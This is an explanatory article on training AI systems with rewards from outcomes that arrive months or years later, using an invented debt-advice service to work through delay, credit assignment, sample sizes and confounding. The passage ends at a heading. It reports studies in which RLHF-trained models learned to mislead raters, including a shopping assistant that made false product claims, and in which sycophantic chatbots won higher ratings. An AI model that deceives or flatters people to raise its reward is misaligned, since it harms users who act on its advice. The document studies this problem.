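# Training AI on outcomes that take months or years to arrive

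## Why reward an AI system for late outcomes, and what makes it hard

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Its policy is the rule that maps situations to actions. For a chatbot, the policy is the language model, which maps the conversation so far to a reply. An episode is one complete run of decisions that ends in one scored outcome. Training distinguishes good behaviour from bad only by the reward, so the results depend heavily on where the reward comes from.

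For chatbots, the reward has mostly come from people's opinions of the answer. An outcome reward is instead computed from what happened in the world after the system acted, such as whether the student passed, the patient recovered or the borrower repaid the loan. Some outcomes arrive within seconds, as when a program passes or fails its tests. But much of what people want from advice, teaching or medicine shows only after months or years, and outcome rewards are both most attractive and hardest to use in these cases.

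### Learning from human ratings

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs, developers train a second model (the reward model) to imitate those ratings, and they then adjust the first model until it scores well with the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities in this procedure. The first is what the developers really want, such as a correct answer, which careful experts with no time limit could establish at great expense. The second is the rating that a hurried person gives. The third is the reward model's estimate of that rating, which is the only one that training directly increases. The rating and the estimate are both proxies, quantities measured or optimised in place of the one that matters. When a proxy differs from the real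 goal, training optimises for the proxy.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens in ordinary training. Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then gave people three minutes to judge whether each answer was right, or ten minutes for each program. After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the share that were correct barely rose. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious faults in the code. It cut the stories so short that in about 86 to 88% of cases the model could not have known the answer, and the reward model never saw the story at all. When they fixed this in one of the settings and switched to a newer base model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with no sign of the original effect. The effect did not return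 even when they restored the cuts, so it seems to have been fragile in any case. They did not repeat the human evaluation. The original result is therefore weak evidence about standard practice. But Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them, and add that this has already happened in commercial systems that learned from their users' feedback.

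With advice there is a reason to expect trouble that does not depend on raters being careless. A program is correct or not at the moment somebody rates it, whereas the worth of advice depends on what happens once the person acts on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that a person who rates advice on the spot has to forecast, and that the forecast draws on what the adviser has just told them. In a simplified form of their notation,

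rating = Σ b(s) × U(s)

where s runs over the ways the world might be, U(s) is how well things would then turn out for the person, and b(s) is the probability that the person gives to s after the conversation. The true value of the advice has the same form, with the real probabilities in place of b(s). So an adviser can raise the rating by improving the person's prospects, or by improving only the person's beliefs about them. Suppose one adviser proposes a repayment plan that keeps 70 people in 100 out of arrears, and says so. Another proposes a plan that keeps out 60 and talks as though it were 90. Ratings at the end of the conversation will favour the second adviser, and training on them will move a policy in that direction.

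Liang and colleagues tried this with a shopping assistant that could see the products' specifications while the buyer could not. Another language model played the buyer and supplied the ratings for training. As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose steadily and the buyer's actual benefit fell sharply. The assistant had learned, for instance, to claim that televisions had a resolution they lacked. The researchers then recruited 200 people as buyers. They rated the assistant trained on immediate ratings 3.74 out of 5 at the end of the conversation, and 2.65 once they learned whether the item met their requirement. They rated a second assistant, trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome, 3.69 and 3.71. The immediate ratings were almost level, so they did not reveal how much the assistants differed in benefit to the buyer. On a scale from −1 for an unsuitable purchase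 to 1 for the cheapest suitable one, the first assistant scored −0.16 and the second 0.43. The experimenters had assigned the shopping requirements, so the size of this gap may not carry over to purchases with real money.

Studies of flattery have found a similar pattern. In the experiments of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed personal conflicts with chatbots, some of which were sycophantic, meaning they readily affirmed whatever the user believed. Users of the sycophantic models became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated those models as better and more trustworthy. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed users for three weeks and found that those with a sycophantic chatbot became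 less satisfied with their real social life. When people could choose a style, a majority chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not for the quality of its advice. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found a missing benefit more than a harm. Chatbots that sought a relationship with the user lifted mood in the moment by about 2.5 percentage points more than chatbots that avoided one, but the gain shrank from session to session and psychosocial health did not improve. A score taken at the end of a session would still have ranked the relationship-seeking chatbot first.

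### Scoring the answer by what followed

The proposed remedy is to wait until an answer's consequences are known, then compute the reward from them. The reward then no longer depends on the person's beliefs, because nobody has to forecast the consequences.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) states the hope most fully. Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. David Silver led the work on the Go program AlphaGo. He now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London laboratory that aims to build a system that learns entirely from its own experience, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, which Huang and Lin wrote for one of its investors. Silver and Sutton call ratings human "prejudgement" because the expert judges an action without seeing what it leads to. They object less to the flattery that ratings invite than to the limit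 ratings set on what the system can learn. Raters can reward only what they recognise as good, so a better strategy that they wouldn't recognise goes unrewarded and the system never settles on it.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes "grounded" rewards instead, which come from the environment itself. A health assistant might learn from resting heart rate, sleep and activity, a language tutor from exam results, and a science agent working on global warming from measured carbon dioxide. Such agents would pursue goals over months or years. They could also take steps that bring no immediate benefit, or even some harm, if these led to better results later. Good debt advice, for example, often begins with the unpleasant step of opening unopened letters.

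A general-purpose assistant has no single number to maximise, so Silver and Sutton propose using a neural network as the reward function. If a user's goal were to get fitter, for example, the network would select and combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward. The user's satisfaction along the way would be used to correct that combination. A small amount of human judgement would then guide a large amount of learning from measurements, though Silver and Sutton acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

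Silver and Sutton's case is strongest where outcomes arrive soon. AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind, started from around 100,000 formal proofs, generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system that could check them quickly, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The examples with a long wait (health, exams, the climate) are proposals, and Silver and Sutton report no results for them. They also note that learning from physical experience can go no faster than physical events, and that new drugs still need trials, which take time. They count this as a possible safety benefit because it could naturally slow AI self-improvement, though it is probably the main drawback for those running the training.

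Grounded signals can still arrive early. Silver and Sutton's list of usable signals includes likes, visits and sales, which arrive almost immediately and which a system can raise through flattery. User satisfaction, which sits at the top of their scheme, brings back the forecasting problem unless users report it after living with the result. In their example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was good, while an expert who reads the recipe can only predict. The protection comes from scoring a result after its consequences have occurred.

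Checking advice by its consequences is at least feasible. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 2,302 UK residents talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for twenty minutes. Most discussed a problem with health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Immediately afterwards, well-being was slightly lower in the advice group than in the control group. Two to three weeks later, with about 95% of participants still taking part, the difference had gone. Advice would therefore have scored below hobby chat if well-being had been measured only right after the conversation, but level with it if measured weeks later.

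About three quarters of the advised participants in the trial said they had followed the advice, and they reported larger gains in well-being than those who had not. But control participants who followed a suggestion about their hobby reported gains at least as large. Without a control group, it would have been easy to credit the advice with an effect that casual conversation also had. Giving the model personal information about the participant improved well-being at follow-up by only 0.05 on the study's composite score, and a training method would have to detect differences about that small. Luettgau and colleagues did not train a model on the outcomes they measured, and they waited weeks, whereas the debt adviser's operator would wait a year.

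### Delay and horizon

An outcome can be separated from an action by a long delay or a long horizon. The delay is the calendar time between the action and the measurement of its outcome, and the horizon is the number of decisions between the action and the outcome it helps to cause.

Waiting a long time for an outcome and working out which decisions led to it are separate problems. A lender might send one of two letters to a customer who has missed a payment, then check a year later whether the account is in order. There is only one decision to credit, but the first outcome takes a year to arrive, and faster computers can't shorten the wait. A software agent, by contrast, might issue a thousand commands within an hour, after which a set of tests passes or fails. The operator can run many copies at once and collect many outcomes by morning. The difficulty in this case is credit assignment,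 which means working out how much each earlier decision contributed to a later outcome.

The standard mathematics registers only the horizon. In the formulation set out by Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

Z = Σ γᵗ × Rₜ

where t numbers the decisions from zero, Rₜ is the reward that follows decision t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The calendar appears nowhere in this. With γ at 0.99, a reward that follows the software agent's thousandth command carries a weight of 0.99⁹⁹⁹, or about 0.00004, in the return from the first command, although only an hour has gone by. The lender's reward carries a weight of 1, although it took a year. One should not read a discount factor as patience measured in months.

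Many real problems combine a long delay with a long horizon. Pignatelli and colleagues write that most decision problems take a long time to complete and give feedback that is late and noisy and that contains little information about its causes, which makes it hard to tell whether a good outcome came from luck or good decisions.

### The debt adviser

In an invented example, a debt-advice service runs on a language model. Each year 100,000 volunteers sign up and agree to a later check, and the model has ten conversations with each of them. Twelve months after the first conversation, the service checks whether each person is in arrears (behind on payments), and 30% are. The reward is 1 for a person who is not in arrears and 0 for a person who is, so the average reward is 0.7.

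The language model is the policy, and one volunteer's ten conversations plus the final check make one episode. If each conversation counts as a single decision, nine more decisions follow the first before the outcome arrives, so the horizon is fairly short even though the delay is very long. A year's intake produces a million conversations and 100,000 outcomes, 30,000 of them bad. If the service had asked for a rating after each conversation, it could have collected up to a million scores, each on the day of the conversation.

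Arrears are also a proxy. Someone can keep up with payments by borrowing from a sister or skipping meals, and a check for arrears won't show it. But arrears are a much better basis for reward than a rating in one respect, because a soothing conversation can't reduce them by itself.

The service will face four difficulties. First, it will get few rounds of feedback, because each round of deploying a policy, observing its outcomes and retraining on them takes at least a year. Second, the signal is weak, because job losses, illness and rent rises also affect who falls into arrears, and a better adviser may shift the 30% only slightly. Third, a single 0 or 1 covers ten conversations and doesn't show which of them helped. Fourth, after a few months of waiting, the operator will be tempted to base the reward on predicted arrears instead of actual arrears, and the policy will then learn to lower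 the predictions rather than arrears themselves.

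## Counting the episodes and the rounds of feedback

Training on late outcomes requires counting the outcomes and the rounds of feedback separately. A system with many users can collect outcomes quickly because many arrive at the same time. Rounds of feedback have to follow one another, so more rounds take more time, however many users there are.

### Outcomes and rounds for the debt adviser

Suppose the debt service launches its first version in month 0 and needs a month for retraining. The first volunteers have their check in month 12, and a second version launches in month 13. The first people it advises have their check in month 25, and a third version launches in month 26, with its first outcomes due in month 38. In three years, the service therefore completes two rounds of feedback, then spends the last ten months giving advice that nobody can score yet.

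If T is the time since launch, D the delay, R the time needed for retraining and n the number of people who join each month, then

outcomes = n × (T − D)

rounds = T ÷ (D + R), rounded down

The service gains about 8,300 volunteers a month, so after 36 months it has about 8,300 × 24, or 200,000, outcomes. Doubling recruitment would double that number, but there would still be only two rounds. Faster retraining would not add a third, because even if retraining took a single day, three rounds would take three years and three days. Only a shorter delay would make much difference. A check after six months would allow five rounds, and a system with outcomes quick enough for five-hour rounds would complete more than 5,000 in the same period.

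The service could retrain every month, as each month's volunteers reach their check. From month 13 it would then release a new version monthly, 24 of them by the end of the third year. But the versions released from month 13 to month 25 all learn from conversations that the original version held. The first version to learn from a retrained version's conversations still appears in month 26, and the next generation after that in month 39. Monthly cohorts are worth having, because recruiting only in the first month of each round would yield about 17,000 outcomes in three years instead of 200,000. They just don't add generations of learning. (The service would also have to keep each volunteer on one version for all ten conversations, or the outcome would belong to a mixture of versions.)

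Generations matter because outcomes provide evidence only about advice that some version gave. If the original adviser never suggests asking creditors to freeze interest, a million outcomes from its conversations will not show whether that works. A retrained version might start suggesting it, and the service would find out a year later whether it worked.

### What delay costs when each person gets one decision

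Theorists have studied the effect of delay most fully in bandit problems. In these, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average payoffs and sees only that option's payoff. The learner's regret is the total reward it misses by not picking the best option every time. For the debt service, the options might be two fixed scripts for the adviser.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay adds a limited amount to the regret in stochastic problems, where each option's payoffs come independently from a fixed distribution. Delay multiplies the regret in adversarial problems, where the payoffs may change over time in any way.

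Their method for stochastic problems takes an ordinary algorithm, designed for immediate feedback, and keeps a queue of results for each option. When the algorithm asks to try an option, it receives a stored result if the queue holds one. If the queue is empty, the method keeps choosing that option in the real world until a result comes in. This works because an old result for an option is as informative as a new one. The expected extra regret is at most

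Σ Δᵢ × Gᵢ

where Δᵢ is how much worse option i is than the best option, and Gᵢ is the largest number of its results that are outstanding at any time. Suppose the worse of two scripts leaves 2 more people in every 100 in arrears. The service always has about 100,000 volunteers waiting for their check, so the delay costs at most 0.02 × 100,000, or 2,000, additional people in arrears. That total stays the same however many years the service runs.

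In an adversarial problem a stored result may be worthless by the time it arrives. Joulani and colleagues therefore run several copies of the ordinary algorithm side by side, and each copy acts again only after it has seen its last result. With a constant delay of d decisions this takes d + 1 copies, each of which handles one decision in every d + 1. If the regret of an ordinary algorithm over n decisions grows with √n, as it typically does, the copies together have a regret of

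(d + 1) × √(n ÷ (d + 1)) = √(d + 1) × √n

so the delay has multiplied it by √(d + 1).

Delay doesn't have to increase regret this much in bandit problems, and Joulani and colleagues had been unable to prove that it must. For K options, T decisions and a delay of d decisions, the earlier guarantee was of order √((d + 1)KT). Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues (2016) showed in *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* that the best achievable is of order √((d + K)T), apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 options and a delay of 100 decisions, the delay then raises regret by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 10. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2022) describes one algorithm that comes close to the best possible regret in both kinds of problem when the delay is fixed, so an operator may not need to know which kind they have.

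Even allowing for the constants it leaves out, the milder formula gives the debt service almost no guarantee. With two options and a delay of 100,000 decisions, √((d + K)T) comes to about 170,000 over 300,000 volunteers, against about 770 with no delay. The service's problem falls somewhere between the two kinds. Nobody chooses the outcomes to defeat it, but a rise in interest rates or a change in the benefit rules can make year-old outcomes misleading. How much harm the delay does probably depends mostly on how often that happens.

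Having few rounds is less of a handicap than one might expect, at least in simple problems. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, had clinical trials in mind, where doctors treat patients in groups and use each group's results to design the next. They studied a choice between two treatments for T patients in M batches. Their policy splits each batch evenly between the treatments and then applies a statistical test. If one treatment is clearly better, all later patients get it. If the test is still inconclusive before the last batch, everyone in that batch gets whichever treatment has done better so far, because anything learned from the last batch would come too late to use. With well-chosen batch sizes, and apart from constants and logarithms, the regret is at most of order

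T^(1 ÷ (2 − 2^(1 − M)))

The exponent falls quickly towards ½, which is the best that anyone can guarantee even when they see every result at once.

| Number of batches | Exponent of T | Value for T = 300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | 4,500 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 1,350 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 830 |
| One patient at a time | 1/2 | 550 |

The number of batches needed to match patient-by-patient learning grows only as log log T, where T is the number of patients. Log log T is about 2.5 for 300,000 patients and 3.1 for eight billion.

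The debt service's two completed rounds give it three batches, so its guaranteed regret would be about two and a half times that of a service that saw every outcome immediately. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because Perchet and colleagues choose the batch sizes to suit T and wait for a whole batch's results, whereas the service has only the first month's outcomes when it retrains in month 13. Still, two rounds may well be enough to choose between two existing scripts.

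### Why a sequence of decisions needs more rounds

The advice that would help a person in their fifth conversation with the debt adviser depends on what they did after the first four. In *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) asked how many times a learner must deploy a new policy in problems like this. The learner may collect a very large number of episodes, N, in each deployment, but N may grow only as a polynomial in the size of the problem, which rules out astronomically large samples. They call the number of deployments needed to find a near-optimal policy the deployment complexity.

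Their results concern problems in which d features of the current situation and action determine, through weighted sums, both the reward and the chances of each possible next situation. Let H be the number of decisions in an episode. If each deployment must use one policy with no randomness in it, the hardest problems need a number of deployments proportional to d × H. If a deployment can mix many policies, for example by giving different users different ones at random, the number is still at least of order

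H ÷ log_d(NH), with the logarithm rounded up

and Huang and colleagues give algorithms that come close to both limits.

The reason is that a learner can't explore a late stage until it knows how to get there. If it knows little about stage 4, it can't choose actions that reliably bring people to stages 5 and 6, so it collects few useful outcomes there. Each deployment lets it learn about a few more stages. Huang and colleagues give the example of a long medical treatment, where patients may refuse to continue if one stage is ineffective, and doctors then learn little about the next. In the debt service, only someone who has opened their letters and listed their creditors can use advice on negotiating with them. One round might teach the adviser how to get people that far, but it would need another to learn what to recommend when they do.

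The following examples illustrate the expression but don't forecast the number of rounds, because the theorem leaves out a constant factor and describes the worst case. If d is 100, and each round has ten conversations and 100,000 volunteers, then NH is a million, the logarithm is 3, and the expression gives a little over three rounds. If each of 200 messages counts as a decision, it gives 50 rounds, which would take 54 years. Adding volunteers barely reduces the number of rounds, and bringing the ten-conversation figure down to one round would take more than 10¹⁷ of them.

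Real problems may be much easier. Huang and colleagues note that the limit can fall if people start out in a wide enough range of situations, or if every situation can be reached within a few steps. A service is close to this if its users already come back for a tenth conversation in all sorts of circumstances, but not if most of them give up after the third.

### How much one outcome can teach

Information theory puts a ceiling on what the outcomes can teach. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the probability of "yes" is p, the answer carries on average

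−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

which is highest, at one bit, when p is 0.5. With 30% of people in arrears it is 0.88 bits. A year's 100,000 outcomes therefore carry about 88,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes, spread over a million conversations.

Language models get far more information than this from ordinary text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of their training, they predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of existing text and then see the right answer. The philosopher Toby Ord compares this with reinforcement learning in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He estimates that each token provides at most 16 bits of information early in pretraining and about 3 bits near the end, when the model can already predict most of the text. An episode of reinforcement learning that ends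 in success or failure provides at most one bit. By his estimate, a model writes more than 10,000 tokens to get that bit on a hard reasoning problem, and perhaps a million on a long task. He concludes that moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. If the debt adviser writes 1,000 tokens in each conversation, it gets about 0.00009 bits per token, close to Ord's figure for reasoning problems.

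Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less from either kind of training. He adds that bits differ in value. Whether a task succeeded is nearly always worth knowing, while much of the text on the internet, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is worth very little. Scores for partial success can carry more than one bit, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. The debt service could try such scores with little effort by sorting the 30% in arrears into four groups of equal size by the amount they owe. Each outcome would then carry 1.48 bits instead of 0.88.

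A score also gives a model less information than a correction. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 1 in 100,000. Seeing that token gives it about 17 bits. If it could only guess a token and learn whether the guess was right, each attempt would give it about 0.0002 bits on average, because the answer would almost always be no. Reinforcement learning works best when success is neither rare nor certain, and the debt adviser meets that condition, with 70% of people out of arrears. As the adviser improved, each outcome would provide less information, down to an average of 0.29 bits if arrears dropped to 5%.

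The base rate is therefore not the main difficulty. Most of those 0.88 bits concern job losses, illness and rent rather than the advice. Suppose the service randomly assigns people to two versions of the adviser, and 31% of those who talk to one version end up in arrears, compared with 29% for the other. Each outcome then gives only about 0.0003 bits of information about which version the person talked to, or about 34 bits over the year.

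### How the length of the task affects the number of episodes

Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate the computation needed to train an AI system that would transform the economy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used the formula

training computation = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the computation the model uses per subjective second, meaning the amount of reading or thinking a person does in a second. K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train a model with P parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). H is now the effective horizon length, roughly how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to produce one data point, rather than a count of decisions. Other things being equal, a task with feedback after an hour takes 60 times as much computation to learn as one with feedback after a minute. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible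 for a transformative system, and she called this her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimate of the computation needed for training ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations, depending on H.

Effective horizon length measures experience rather than calendar time, so ten conversations about debt might count as only a few hours. Cotra points out that training on episodes of several subjective years would mean running the model much faster than real time and including human interaction in only a tiny part of the data. The debt service can't train this way, because all its outcomes come from real borrowers.

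Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested how the amount of data needed grows with the horizon. A model labelled pictures of handwritten digits and immediately received a reward of 1 for each correct label. Its answers did not affect later pictures. The researchers made the task harder by crediting each reward to earlier answers as well as the one that earned it. They varied h, the number of steps over which the algorithm spread this credit, from 1 to 256, and counted how many labels a model had to attempt before it was right 99% of the time.

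In theory, the noise in each training update has one part that comes from the task itself and another that comes from crediting the wrong answers. The second part is zero when h is 1 and grows almost in proportion to h after that. Collecting proportionally more data cancels the extra noise, so the number of samples should be

samples = a + b × h

where a and b depend on the model and on the accuracy required. The measurements followed this closely, though less well for short horizons and larger models. At very short horizons the number of samples even fell as h rose, which Hilton and colleagues suspect was a fault in their settings.

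On this result, a long horizon adds less to the training required than Cotra's formula would imply with the task's length as H. If a is much larger than b × h, making the task longer hardly matters. Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether any realistic task is long enough for the fixed part to become negligible. But their task left out most of what makes long tasks hard. The reward came at every step, the model never had to explore, and outside events added no noise. Cotra's effective horizon length is supposed to cover sparse and noisy rewards as well, so the experiment tested only one component of it. The debt adviser has a horizon of ten conversations and a great deal of noise, so the noise may be a bigger problem than the horizon.

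The horizon of a real task is also hard to determine. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at the forecasting organisation Epoch, compares balancing a pole, where feedback takes less than a second, with running a company, where it takes months or years, a difference of up to eight orders of magnitude. But people learning to run companies probably get much of their feedback sooner, and nobody knows how to divide the long task into shorter parts. The paper concludes, on evidence it calls weak, that the hypothesis can't reliably predict how much computation a long task needs. One reason is that training on shorter or easier tasks first can greatly reduce the data needed from the long task.

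### Whether short tasks can teach the skills for long ones

The counts so far may overstate how much feedback is needed, because a modern language model doesn't learn debt advice from scratch. It has already read about budgeting, insolvency law and how to talk to frightened people. On this view, the late outcomes only have to select among things the model can already do. Choosing one of 1,000 candidate versions takes about 10 bits, far fewer than 88,000, although noise would offset much of the difference.

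Cotra makes a similar argument using a robot that has to learn to control a complicated body, with feedback at every step, and also to walk left, which is rewarded only after 10,000 steps. Controlling the body is hard and might take a million data points, while the rule "keep going left" is so simple that ten might be enough. The average horizon per data point would then be about 1.1 steps, not 10,000. She also cites a real case, OpenAI's system for the video game Dota. A typical game lasts about 20 minutes, but the system became strong with a training horizon of only about two minutes. Its long-term strategy stayed mediocre, but its excellent short-term tactics made up for that, which is encouraging if good tactics are enough.

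The most widely quoted evidence on longer tasks comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it, and defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after METR's first paper on them. METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. By May 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR considers its current tasks unreliable beyond 16 hours.

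Models can do much longer tasks than they could a year or two ago, but this is weak evidence that skill transfers from short tasks to long ones, because developers have been lengthening the training tasks too. Ord describes training on longer and longer tasks as the cutting edge of reinforcement learning. One of the main researchers on METR's study warns that any task a computer can grade can also be used for training, and that it is hard to build a test more realistic than the laboratories' own training. A clean test of transfer would be to train a model only on short tasks and then measure its performance on long ones.

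The same author's cautions matter even more when an outcome takes a year to arrive. A time horizon measures the human labour that a model can replace, and the model usually finishes much faster than a person would. It doesn't measure how well a model learns from outcomes that arrive late. The tasks are mostly software and research problems, and METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. All the tasks are self-contained, and none involves several exchanges with a person. The author therefore calls it "fraught" to speculate about what a time horizon of months or years would mean. A model that can write software for two days without help might still be unable to predict which repayment plan a worried person will keep to until next spring.

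Ord also suggests that transfer may be limited because reinforcement learning makes a system much better at the tasks it trains on but little better at others. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at particular games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. He offers this only as a hypothesis about language models, which may transfer better than those systems did because pretraining has already given them broad abilities.

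Pretraining and short tasks should greatly reduce the number of outcomes the debt service needs for general skills, such as writing clearly or working out a budget. They help much less with facts that only show up after a year, such as whether people abandon a strict plan more often than a lenient one. If somebody has already studied such a question, the model may have read the answer, but otherwise the service has to wait for it.

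### Whether skill also settles what the system aims at

Even if the skill transferred completely, that wouldn't determine what the system uses it for. A model that can plan a year ahead could use that ability to keep a borrower out of arrears or to keep the borrower pleased with the service, since both take foresight and an understanding of the person.

Cotra gives arithmetic as an example of a skill that should carry over from short tasks to longer ones. A large enough model that has learned to add numbers of many different lengths will probably add longer ones correctly, because the rules of addition are the simplest way to get all the short sums right. A model's aims may not carry over as reliably. In a short conversation, helping a person and pleasing them often require the same reply, so a model can score well in training with either aim. Over a year the two aims can lead to different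 advice, and the short conversations don't determine which one the model will follow. A more skilled version of Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant, trained on the same immediate ratings, might have done its buyers more harm.

Training on the twelve-month outcome favours advice that keeps people out of arrears over advice that only pleases them, and a capable model may not need many outcomes to shift in that direction. But the reward doesn't depend on anything that happens after month 12. Suppose one plan gets a person through month 12 by using up their savings and fails in month 14, while another is sound for years. Both earn a reward of 1, so the training won't favour the sound plan, however many volunteers take part. A model might still favour it because it has learned elsewhere what good advice looks like, but the operator would have to check on people again after month 14 to find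 out.

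## Finding the effect of advice in noisy and confounded outcomes

After waiting a year for outcomes, the debt service has to work out whether the advice affected them. Chance events such as job losses can easily hide a real improvement. Confounding, in which a common cause of the action and the outcome makes their correlation misleading, can make useless advice look effective. Having more users reduces the errors due to chance but not the errors due to confounding.

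### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose the service assigns its volunteers at random to two versions of the adviser, which form the two arms of an experiment. A rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each arm is

n = 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the share of people in arrears and d is the smallest difference between the versions that the service wants to detect. The term p(1 − p) is the variance of an outcome that is either 0 or 1, and measures how much people's outcomes differ from all causes combined. The formula squares d because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of people, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people.

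The 16 comes from two conventions. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the difference between the arms, is √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n). Researchers usually accept a difference as real only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which limits false alarms to 5% when the versions are equally good. They also usually want the experiment's statistical power, its chance of detecting a difference that exists, to be 80%. This requires the true difference to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.8 in all. Setting d to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives n = 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p) ÷ d², where 2 × 2.8² is about 16.

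With 30% of people in arrears, p(1 − p) is 0.21. A full year's intake puts 50,000 people in each arm, which is enough to detect a change of about 0.8 percentage points. A change of 0.2 points would be well worth having, because it would keep another 200 people in every 100,000 out of arrears. But detecting it would take 840,000 people per arm, or almost 17 years of intake.

If the service looked for the 0.2-point change with one year's volunteers, it would have about one chance in ten of finding it. A positive result would also overstate the change, because with so few people only an estimate of at least 0.57 points, nearly three times the true value, passes the threshold. If the service instead skipped the test and kept whichever version had fewer people in arrears, it would choose correctly about three times in four. That may be good enough for picking between two versions, but a training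 method that makes many small changes on evidence of this quality will get about a quarter of them wrong.

Advertisers have the same problem, and better data on it than most. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 randomised experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms spent $2.8 million on online advertisements. In their representative retail campaign, the advertiser spent 14 cents per person. The average person bought $7 worth of goods during the campaign, with a standard deviation of $75, because most people bought nothing and a few bought a lot. To earn a 25% return, the campaign had to raise sales by 35 cents per person. That is 0.0047 of a standard deviation, almost the same as the 0.0044 for a 0.2-point change in arrears. For outcomes measured in dollars, the variance replaces p(1 − p) in the rule,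 so an experiment to detect this effect would need about 735,000 people per arm.

Lewis and Rao calculate that an experiment with 200,000 people in total would miss this profitable campaign about 74% of the time, while one with 2 million would usually detect it. Most of their experiments reached hundreds of thousands of people or more, yet only three of the 25 could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), reports that the median confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide, a range that can easily include both a heavy loss and a large profit.

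Lewis and Rao caution that small firms and new products may be different, since their advertising can have a larger effect relative to their sales. Similarly, the debt service may find it easy to show that its adviser is better than no adviser, but much harder to show that the fifth version is better than the fourth. It can reduce the noise a little by adjusting for what it knew about people when they joined. If their income, rent and debts explained a fifth of the variation in arrears, the service would need a fifth fewer people.

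### Why followers and non-followers are a poor comparison

Without an experiment, comparing people who followed the advice with those who didn't can make useless advice look effective. Suppose the adviser's repayment plan has no effect, and half of the volunteers have a steady income. Of these, 60% follow the plan and 20% end up in arrears, whether or not they follow it. Of the people without a steady income, 30% follow the plan and 40% end up in arrears, again whether or not they follow it. Then 26.7% of all followers are in arrears, compared with 32.7% of the rest. The plan appears to reduce arrears by 6 points, which is 30 times the improvement that the service would need 17 years to detect. With 100,000 people the standard error is only about 0.3 points, so the result would look very reliable.

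Comparing people with similar incomes would remove this error, but the service would have to know about every other common cause, such as a person's health, their habits or a brother who helps with the paperwork. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) gives an example from streaming services. People with more free time watch more now and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions, so early viewing appears to improve retention more than it does.

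A little confounding distorts an estimate more when the true effect is small. In an example from Lewis and Rao, an advertisement costs half a cent and each extra sale earns $30, so it breaks even if it persuades one person in 6,000. If the people who see it were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy, that difference is 600 times the break-even effect. Yet in 2008 the president of comScore, which supplies data to advertisers, recommended comparing the purchases of people who had seen an advertisement with those of people who hadn't, and reported a 300% improvement by this method.

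Confounding can also make good advice look harmful. A sensible debt adviser recommends insolvency mainly to people who already have no realistic way to repay their debts. These people will have worse outcomes than average, and a system that learned from the raw correlation would stop recommending insolvency to those who need it.

### What random assignment fixes and what it leaves

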